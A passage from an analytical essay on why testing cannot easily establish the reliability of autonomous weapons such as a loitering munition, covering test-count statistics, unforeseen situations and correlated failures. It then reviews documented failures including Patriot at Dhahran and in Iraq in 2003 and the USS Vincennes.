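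*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a munition passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%, because a munition that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 tests only about once in twenty attempts. The bound is not an estimate of the actual failure rate, which could be zero. But 300 clean tests are too few to distinguish a perfect munition from one that fails once in 500 engagements.

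A single failure during the tests raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Live firings cannot supply such numbers. At $100,000 a round, 30,000 firings would cost $3 billion, and at ten every working day they would take twelve years. A missile programme is more likely to fire dozens of rounds before approval, and a cheap drone might allow a few hundred. One hundred firings without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%.

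Engineers can run more tests on the same budget by removing the warhead and making the munition turn away just before impact, so that it can be reused. If each flight includes 20 engagements, 1,500 flights provide 30,000, which a well-funded programme could afford. But 20 engagements on one afternoon, over the same field and against the same three vehicles, provide much less evidence than 20 separate tests.

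### The limits of testing very reliable software

In civil aviation, the best-known requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order by testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a single failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

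The munition is an easier case. At ten engagements an hour, one failure in 10,000 engagements is one failure in 1,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would place on the border between low and moderate reliability. Their result rules out using tests alone to claim an airliner's level of safety for the munition, but it doesn't show that testing it is hopeless. Ashmore, writing from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

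The required number of tests also depends on what counts as one trial. Butler and Finelli's formula for the chance of a failure within *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), where *K* is the number of inputs per hour and *p* is the chance of failing on each. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour, and any of them could set off a wrong attack. To keep the risk for a one-hour flight below 1 in 10,000, the software could fail on no more than about one image in a billion. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty because it treats consecutive images as independent when they are nearly identical. Counting whole engagements is more sensible, but an engagement must then include every object the munition could have attacked but did not.

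Two honest people can report very different failure rates for the same weapon if they count different things. Scharre (2016) notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a rate of 18%. A Pentagon task force pointed out that the batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so the rate per observation was tiny. The rate per observation better measures how often the system misidentified what it detected, but the 18% is a better guide to how far anyone should have trusted the system once it fired.

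Programmers usually repair the faults that tests expose, and Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the resulting improvement. They used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

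Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

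Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone with no other information about a system, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing, after a failure-free time *t*₀, is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. By this formula, 5,000 tests without a failure would give the munition a 91% chance of completing the next 500 engagements without one, but only a 50% chance of completing the next 5,000. Other evidence, such as a developer's success with earlier products, can improve these odds, but only modestly, because a developer has seldom built many similar products and nobody has a good measure of how similar they are.

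### Situations that the tests never included

A clean record cannot show directly how the munition behaves in a kind of situation that never came up. Testers can nevertheless estimate how often it will meet one, using a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Testers sort the tests into kinds, such as "tank beside a bus in rain", and count how many kinds occurred exactly once. If *N* is the number of tests and *N*₁ the number of kinds seen once, then

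chance that the next situation is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁/*N*.

If a test's kind occurred only once, none of the other tests were like it, so it would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. With 5,000 tests and 100 kinds seen once, this is true of 100 tests, or 2%. If future engagements come from the same source as the tests, about 2% of them should also be of a new kind. In 500 engagements, the munition would meet about ten.

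The munition may still handle those ten engagements correctly. In this example, it also passed the 100 tests whose kinds occurred only once, which is some evidence that it can handle new kinds of situation, provided that its training data did not include those kinds. Applying the rule of three to those 100 tests gives a failure rate below 3% in new kinds of situation. Multiplying this by the 2% chance of meeting one gives 0.06%, the same limit that the rule gives for all 5,000 tests.

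If the tests are a random sample of the war to come, the clean record already takes account of rare situations. The estimate is most useful as a warning of how much this conclusion depends on the sample being random. When one engagement in fifty involves something new, the testers have no direct results for it and must assume that new situations in the war will resemble those that came up in testing.

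The result also depends on how finely the testers sort conditions. If they merge "rain" with "snow", fewer kinds will have appeared only once and the estimate will fall, although the munition hasn't changed. Neither formula applies to tests that engineers have picked for variety. The earlier set of five tests covered every pair of four factors, and each test was a different combination. The formula for new kinds would therefore put the chance of a new combination at 100%, although those five were nearly a third of the 16 that exist. Engineers choose such tests to find faults quickly, and they need a separate random sample to estimate a failure rate.

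### Whether the tests resemble the war

Littlewood and Strigini insist that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody can measure it in one environment and calculate it for another. The munition shows why. Suppose it fails in 1 in 10,000 engagements in open country and 1 in 50 in towns, and that 1% of the tests take place in towns. Its average failure rate in the tests is

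0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,300. If the front moves and 60% of engagements are in towns, the rate rises to about 1 in 83. The software is the same, but it is now forty times as dangerous.

Testers who know the failure rate in each setting can recalculate the average when the mix of settings changes, but to learn those rates they need enough tests in every setting. If only 300 of 30,000 tests (1%) take place in towns, then even if all 300 succeed, they support only the claim that the failure rate in towns is below 1 in 100. Proving a rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of 20 settings would take 600,000 tests.

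Representative testing is sometimes possible. Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial projects in which later use confirmed predictions from tests. Those projects could observe their future users, whereas a weapons programme has to guess which war its product will be used in. The computer scientists Harel, Marron and Sifakis make the broader point in *Autonomics* (2019) that new objects and events will appear in the world after engineers have finished an autonomous system. *Autonomics* describes ordinary machines, such as a robot that parks cars and may find a pet asleep underneath one. A munition's surroundings can change faster. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists changes after launch among the possible causes of failure in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), including changes in the environment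 and in the circumstances that justified using force.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on the ethics of preparing for war, argues that it is harder to generalise from tests of weapons that use AI than from tests of conventional ones. It recommends repeating some of the tests whenever an army takes the weapon to a new environment. Those repeat tests would have covered the move from fields to towns, if the army had time to run them before the fighting reached the towns.

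### Whether the simulator resembles reality

A computer can run a million engagements in an afternoon. If none fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in a million, but only in the simulator. To say anything about real engagements, testers must also know how often the simulator gives a different result from reality:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of disagreement.

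Engineers can measure how often a simulation disagrees with reality only by running the same engagement both in simulation and live. Suppose 300 live trials all match their simulated versions. By the rule of three, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 1%. Without further knowledge about the simulator, the upper bound on the real failure rate therefore stays slightly above 1%, however many more simulations they run.

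Engineers know more than the test record alone shows. The physics of a glide or a turn is well understood, so a simulator that predicts 300 flight paths correctly will probably predict the next thousand. Engineers have much less reason to trust how it models a frightened crew, or wet camouflage netting seen through a scratched lens. The bound also assumes that every disagreement hides a failure, when many will be harmless. For both reasons the bound is pessimistic, but less so for cases involving people, where the simulator is weakest.

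Specialists have not agreed on how to show that a simulator is good enough. Harel and colleagues name realistically simulating environments that include people as one of three main challenges for the field. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015) reported that simulation had not yet replaced many physical tests in military programmes. The department's newer guidance gives simulators a much larger role, alongside live trials. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* prefers data from real conditions when the risks of using a weapon are especially high.

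### Tests that repeat each other

The rule of three treats every test as a new piece of evidence. Suppose the testers run 5,000 engagements in 50 days at one range, 100 a day. Within a day the light, the vehicles and the ground hardly change, so if the munition passes in the morning it will probably pass in the afternoon. Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which they meet when they interview several members of one household. With *m* tests in each group and a correlation *ρ* between results in the same group, *n* tests are worth roughly

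*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 5,000 tests are worth about 460, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.06% to 0.65%. If results within a day always agree, the 5,000 tests are worth 50. Testers can reduce the problem by moving the range, changing the vehicles and spreading the flights over a year, all of which cost money.

Engineers can also be tempted to assume independence so that they can run fewer tests. Suppose the munition attacks only when two separately built classifiers, one using a camera and the other using heat, both recognise a tank. If each wrongly flags 1 harmless object in 100 and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same object only once in 10,000. The engineers would then need only a few hundred tests of each classifier to calculate the combined error rate.

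Butler and Finelli examined systems in which several versions of a program vote on an answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But testing cannot justify the assumption of independence, because testers would have to look for joint failures directly to show that they are this rare, and that takes as long as testing the whole system. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, which ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together often enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

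Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For example, a tank under a sheet-metal shed has a strange outline, and the metal may also hide its engine's heat. A second classifier still helps, and in experiments, separate versions used together did better than single ones. But engineers cannot claim the full benefit without testing the pair together.

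### Updates and learning after approval

A record of successful tests applies only to the version of the program that was tested. Suppose a munition passes 30,000 tests and then attacks an ambulance in the next one. The engineers add pictures of ambulances to the training data and retrain the network, which changes most of its weights. The new version probably handles ambulances better, but it hasn't been through the 30,000 tests that the old version passed.

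Most statistical models of software repair assume that fixes work. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a safety-critical program. They see no remedy except running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to conventional code affects only a few lines, but they can seldom show that the effects of retraining a network are similarly contained.

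Repeating 30,000 simulated tests takes little effort, so engineers should do it after every change. A repeat mainly shows that the new version can still do what the old one could. If the engineers used failures in those tests to decide what to change, the tests are no longer a random sample of situations the software has not met, and the rule of three no longer applies. The engineers then need new tests to support a new claim about the failure rate.

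If an army freezes its weapon's software, the test evidence stays valid, but the program may not have been tested on newer enemy tactics, such as hiding a tank under a shed. If the army updates the software every month to keep up with the enemy, it deploys each version with only a month's evidence. In wartime, updating will often be the right choice, since a program tested thoroughly for last year's battlefield may be more dangerous than one tested lightly for today's, but the army should not then quote the old version's failure rate for the new one.

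Some systems continue learning in use. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes them from the static systems that make up most of today's AI. A certificate describes a weapon at one moment, so it becomes less reliable as the weapon changes. The enemy also supplies some of the data the weapon learns from and can distort it with decoys, camouflage and jamming. According to the commentary, recent incidents with autonomous drones in Ukraine did not involve this kind of learning, so the danger still lies in the future. Developers can avoid that danger by collecting data in the field, retraining the system at home and testing the result before deploying it.

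### An enemy who looks for the worst case

An average failure rate is a sum. If situation *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of engagements and the munition fails in it with probability *fᵢ*, the average is

*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *wₖfₖ*.

An enemy will try to raise the share of whichever situation has the highest *f*.

Suppose the munition always fails when a vehicle tows a certain kind of trailer, and this happens in 1 of every 20,000 engagements. The flaw adds 0.005% to the average failure rate. In 30,000 representative tests, the trailer would appear 1.5 times on average, and there is about a 22% chance it would never appear. The munition could therefore be certified as having a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 despite the flaw. An enemy who discovers the flaw can tow such trailers wherever the munitions are used, raising the failure rate there to 100%. More testing of the same kind makes it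 less likely that a flaw this rare goes undetected, but rarer ones will remain.

The enemy has to find the flaw before exploiting it. *Autonomics* predicts that opponents will systematically explore an autonomous system's weaknesses, and a captured munition would give them time to do so. Scharre calls exploiting predictable behaviour "behavioural hacking" and cites automated share trading, where US prosecutors charged a London trader with having manipulated the market before the 2010 "flash crash". How much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

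An enemy gains more from some failures than from others. An army hiding its tanks wants the munition to miss them, but it gains nothing if the munition hits a farmer's lorry instead. Tests may therefore predict the average rate of civilian harm in combat better than they predict the rate of missed targets. There are serious exceptions, since an enemy might want to turn the munition against the soldiers who launched it, or make it hit a civilian bus to get pictures of the bus burning.

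### The same error in every copy

If 1,000 human crews each have one engagement a day, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target, together they will average about one such mistake a day. They would make more than five in a day about once every 1,700 days, and 1,000 in a day practically never.

If 1,000 munitions that share a flaw replaced the crews, the average could still be one mistake a day. Suppose a low sun at a certain angle triggers the flaw on one day in 1,000, and every munition attacks the wrong thing that day. A commander who compared only the averages would think the two forces equally safe, even though the munitions make all their mistakes at once.

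Scharre's assessment centres on this difference. He expects a software flaw in one weapon to be present in all identical ones, whereas people in the same situation may reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. He argues that even if an autonomous weapon fails less often than one under human control, a whole fleet failing together could be catastrophic. Armies should therefore add up the damage that all the copies in use could do before someone stops them.

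That sum depends on the weapon's design as well as its software. Scharre compares HARM, an American missile that flies toward a known radar for about four and a half minutes, with Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours. The same recognition error is more dangerous in Harpy because it has longer to find a wrong target. Each Harpy can destroy only one target, and operators who notice the error can stop launching more, though they may be unable to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. By the same reasoning, launching 200 loitering munitions together is riskier than launching them one after another, because operators have no chance to notice an error and hold back the rest.

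Human errors are less independent than the example of the crews suggests. Soldiers share training, maps and rumours, and one outdated list of coordinates can send many careful pilots to the wrong building. Errors in weapons that run the same software are still much less independent. For this reason, testers who fly 1,000 identical copies of a weapon over the same field on the same afternoon learn a lot about manufacturing defects but very little about the shared software.

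### What failure rate would be acceptable

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a critical system is based on the risk across a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this rate gives about a one in ten chance of a single such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That does not seem an unreasonable demand, since each aircraft has many critical systems.

The same approach works for the munition. If an army expects to use 20,000 munitions with five engagements each, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about ten unintended engagements out of 100,000. A government that would tolerate only one needs a rate of 1 in 100,000, and 300,000 tests without a failure to support it. The calculation cannot settle how many to tolerate, which is partly a moral question. It also treats every unintended engagement as equally bad, so a serious requirement would set separate limits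 for different kinds of harm.

Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because defending against the enemy depends on advanced technology, while preventing accidents favours simple designs. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* likewise argues that militaries may have to accept some risk of failure and focus on making weapons fail harmlessly. The munition, for example, could crash in an empty field when its sensors disagree.

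### The comparison with human soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, proposes a different standard, under which a weapon is acceptable if it follows the law of war better than soldiers do in the same circumstances. He thinks machines could eventually meet it. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the situation is clear. It also feels no fear or anger, and would not stick to a first impression to avoid a frightening alternative.

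Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes an anonymous survey of more than 1,700 American soldiers and marines in Iraq, which the US Army's Surgeon General organised in 2006. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment, which fits his view that emotion causes much of the harm.

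Comparing the munition with people makes the statistical task much easier if people fail often. If soldiers attack the wrong thing in 1 engagement in 100, then 300 representative tests without a failure are enough to show that the munition is probably no worse. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, where human failure is so common that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

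Nobody has a good figure for soldiers' failure rate per engagement. The survey can't supply one because it has no count of engagements, and people may under-report their own offences even anonymously. It measured attitudes and admitted misconduct, mostly of a kind that a loitering munition could neither commit nor prevent, such as kicking a prisoner. It didn't measure how often marines mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. The 84% of tanks that American soldiers identified correctly is closer to what the comparison needs, but that figure leaves out false alarms. In its 2015 strategy, the Department of Defense listed performance relative to a human operator among the measures that testers of autonomous systems still lacked.

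It is also unclear which human should set the standard. The munition would replace an artillery crew, or an operator who watches a video feed from safety and approves each target, rather than a frightened rifleman at a checkpoint. Scharre uses the operator as the standard, comparing an autonomous weapon with an otherwise similar one that waits for a person's approval. Much of Arkin's evidence about fear and anger is less relevant to that comparison, since the operator's life is not in danger. But operators also get tired, and jamming may cut their link to the weapon.

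Even a fair comparison of averages would leave out how errors cluster. If soldiers make 20 scattered mistakes in a campaign and the munitions make 10, the munitions are better by Arkin's standard. A commander might still prefer the soldiers if all 10 of the munitions' mistakes could hit one hospital convoy within a minute. The commander could also reasonably choose the munitions, because they make fewer mistakes and engineers can correct a shared flaw once they know about it.

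Testers could narrow the uncertainty by giving human operators and the munition's software the same engagements and sensor data. If operators err in 2% of cases and the software in 1%, about 2,300 engagements for each would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates are 2 and 1 in 10,000, each would need about 235,000. Operators would be calm on a test range, so the trial would probably understate how often people err in war. The software would also face conditions that its developers had chosen, without an enemy trying to deceive it.

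## Failures of fielded weapons in situations their designers had not foreseen

In a war, unlike in a trial, nobody chooses the conditions a weapon will face. Official inquiries have examined several wartime failures in detail. The best documented involve Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and Aegis, the radar and combat system on many US warships. Neither is much like the loitering munition, but in both, people may have only a minute to act on the output of software that tracks or classifies objects. These accidents show how failures arise, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate because they are not a random sample of engagements.

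### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe that flew at up to about 1,500 mph. They expected each battery to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead kept batteries in fixed positions to defend against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about 3,750 mph. On 25 February, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery protecting the air base there had been running for more than 100 hours and did not fire.

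GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, traces the failure to the way the software kept time. When the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the software predicts where the object will be next and then looks only in that area, the "range gate". If it finds the object there, it treats it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software converted the count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the software lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. In 100 hours, the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

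3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate away from the target.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, which is faster than 3,750 mph (about 1,700 metres a second). They may therefore be somewhat too large, but the software was still searching in the wrong place.

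The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in SIAM News in 1992 that the total running time mattered because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the code but not to others. A prediction needs only the short interval between two radar detections, so the errors would have cancelled if both times had been wrong by almost the same amount.

The Army had received a warning two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear the recorders would shut the system down. The Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, which at that rate would take about 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation, because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long.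 They corrected the software by 16 February and on 21 February warned crews about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

GAO concluded that a software problem had caused the failure, and Army officials generally agreed with its account. The conversion was inaccurate from the first second, but the error did little harm during the few hours of use the designers had assumed. The Army later ran an endurance test to check for similar problems.

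### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, reports in *Patriot Wars* where the mode's engagement rules came from. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him they were taken from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing by default suited Safeguard, but Patriot operates in lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, then came to rely on it after using it against Scuds in 1991.

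By 2003, Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and the Army trained crews to trust the software. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks. But the invasion of Iraq involved only nine engagements of ballistic missiles, alongside about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The Army claimed success in all nine engagements, while the board counted eight successes and a probable ninth. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft.

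If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements instead of 18%. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* similarly argues that automation would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. Patriot's labels, like those of the munition's classifier, were less trustworthy because real targets were rare.

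Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's descent fitted the classification criteria, which were very broad because they reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

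The software also took into account that the jet had not identified itself as friendly. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers radio challenges from their own side. An encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the attack, but none came. The board thought the most likely reason was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had also not loaded the codes for an unencrypted challenge. The board counted that as a contributory factor, although IFF equipment without power might not have answered either challenge.

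The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to fire early and trust the system, and their training had covered false alarms only briefly. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

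The British board listed eight contributing factors, including flight routes that took too little account of where the Patriots were. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. The findings are compatible because the British board counted the rules the crew followed among the causes.

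On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts conflict. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version, in which one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and a second battery then did the same. The agreement between the two batteries made the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how a jet came to look like a much faster missile.

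Hawley says that radar interference had created a false missile track, and that the software had not mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fired by itself. The interceptor flew towards the supposed missile, searched for it with its own sensor and found the F/A-18.

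Hawley worked on the Army's follow-up study, and his version explains what Central Command's leaves open. But he published it 14 years after the losses, and he had been warning about automatic mode since 1992, so they supported a case he had already made. The Defense Science Board, which had access to classified briefings, said that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes. If Central Command's version is right, the second battery's agreement was weaker evidence than the operators thought. Both batteries were the same type of system and were observing the same aircraft, so their errors were unlikely to be independent.

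The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed satellite radio links to headquarters and software that classified objects better. Hawley is less confident in operators as a safeguard, because people are poor at watching a screen for hours and then intervening correctly within a minute. He says similar errors still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

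*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, puts more weight on decisions made during development. It argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk, and that contractors were too far removed from the soldiers who would use Patriot. Hawley's evidence partly supports this. He describes automatic mode as almost all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. Better training would have made crews more sceptical of the system, but it would not have given them more opportunities to intervene.

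### USS Vincennes, 1988

Aegis left more of the decision to people. The Navy never claimed that Aegis could identify an aircraft's type. The system can track many aircraft at long range, which normally gives a crew time to judge what they are, but the crew lost much of that time because its ship was close to an airfield.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser's captain decided to fire on the airliner. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

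The ship's sensors had collected accurate data. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) established this from the ship's recordings, which show the airliner climbing. But one reading misled the crew. An operator picked up an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he labelled the aircraft an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had set his equipment to that area, and it did not follow the airliner unless he adjusted it by hand.

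A sailor then reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing. Three others supported his report, perhaps not independently. The officer advising the captain passed it on without checking the display in front of him. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain, occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, relied on that officer. The airliner was above 13,000 feet when he fired.

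Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment". Once he was certain that an F-14 was attacking, he may have misperceived information that did not fit. The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the final report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. Both considered the captain's decision reasonable, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible. However, they were judging their own forces, and the investigators lacked evidence from Iran such as the airliner's flight recorder. The finding about the airliner's altitude is more secure because it comes from recordings that contradict the crew's testimony.

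The case is strong evidence that putting a person in the decision does not remove the danger. A program that read the altitude directly would have detected that the aircraft was climbing. It might still have fired, because the aircraft was approaching the ship and had not answered the ship's warnings. Local orders also required crews to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", an instruction Crist decided to correct. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label. If he was right, a program that followed the same orders could have shot down the airliner without misreading anything.

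Crowe recommended showing on the main screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and making crucial information easier to pick out. These changes would help crews that looked at the screen. Crist also wanted the Navy to include stress in its battle simulations, which would test whether crews look at the screen under stress.

### Recent cases with less evidence

The US Navy's drone boats had accidents in 2025 during trials that combined boats and control software from different companies. Reuters reported that August that one boat had stalled during a test off California, and another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the water. Neither accident involved a decision to attack. A person with direct knowledge of the tests told Reuters that software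 failures and human error were to blame, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. That account comes from an unnamed source, not an official inquiry, but it is a plausible example of the Pentagon's warning to testers that components which work separately may fail together.

If Human Rights Watch's account of outdated data is right, the critical assumption in the US strike on the Minab school in February 2026 was that an old description of the place was still true. In that case, better image recognition would have helped only if someone had used it to check the old description against a recent picture. US forces used AI to help identify and prioritise targets in Iran, but this does not establish that software selected the school. Several commercial models later marked the school in the Vals AI tests, but those results are not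 evidence about the software the military used in February.

Even less evidence exists about the drone attacks that killed people in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, in July 2026. The claim that the drones were fully autonomous is an inference from their wreckage. Wreckage can include a camera and a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but those parts would also be useful on a drone that a person steers, or one that follows a target a person has selected. The absence of a radio receiver would be stronger evidence, though the drone might still have been flying to fixed coordinates. To show that software chose the victims, investigators would need the program, its settings or a record of the flight. Without such evidence, nobody can say whether the software misidentified a target, carried out its instructions correctly or made no targeting decision.

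### Which failures better scenario coverage would have caught

| Case | Main kind of cause | Would wider scenario coverage have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Coding error, hidden by a wrong assumption about use | Yes, with a test of more than 20 hours |
| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong assumption about use; missing situation | Probably |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Disputed; human-machine misunderstanding in Hawley's account | Perhaps, with real crews and current procedures |
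| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Human-machine misunderstanding | Not by testing the software alone |
| Drone boats, 2025 | Coding error where separate systems connect, with human error | Probably, in earlier joint tests |
| Minab, 2026 | Stale data, if the reports are right | Probably not |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The Dhahran failure is the easiest to reproduce. The shift of the range gate depended on how long the system had been running and how fast the target was moving. Tests that covered every pair of factors would have exposed the problem if they had included a Scud's speed and a running time above 20 hours. But testers who expected crews to use the system for a few hours could easily have chosen running times of one, four and eight hours and reported complete coverage.

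To test for the Tornado case, testers would have needed a friendly jet descending towards a battery without answering its identification challenges. Neither condition is unusual. The Defense Science Board says that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, so any list of test cases should have included a friendly aircraft that did not respond. A realistic test would also have included thousands of friendly flights for every few missiles.

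According to Hawley, no test before the war could have included the exact circumstances of the F/A-18 loss, because commanders introduced the standby arrangement after the Tornado loss. A short rehearsal of the new procedure might have revealed that "ready" meant "fire". Armies change how they use weapons throughout a war, and a new procedure can make a weapon behave differently even if nobody changes its code.

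Stale data are harder to find by testing, because the test oracle may contain the same mistake. If testers had taken their expected answers from an old list of military sites, they would have scored a strike on the Minab school as a success. To catch the error, they would have needed independent, recent information about the place, as would the officers planning the strike. The loitering munition could fail in the same way if its map of hospitals and schools were several years old. Its one-hour limit would not help, because the map would already be out of date at launch.

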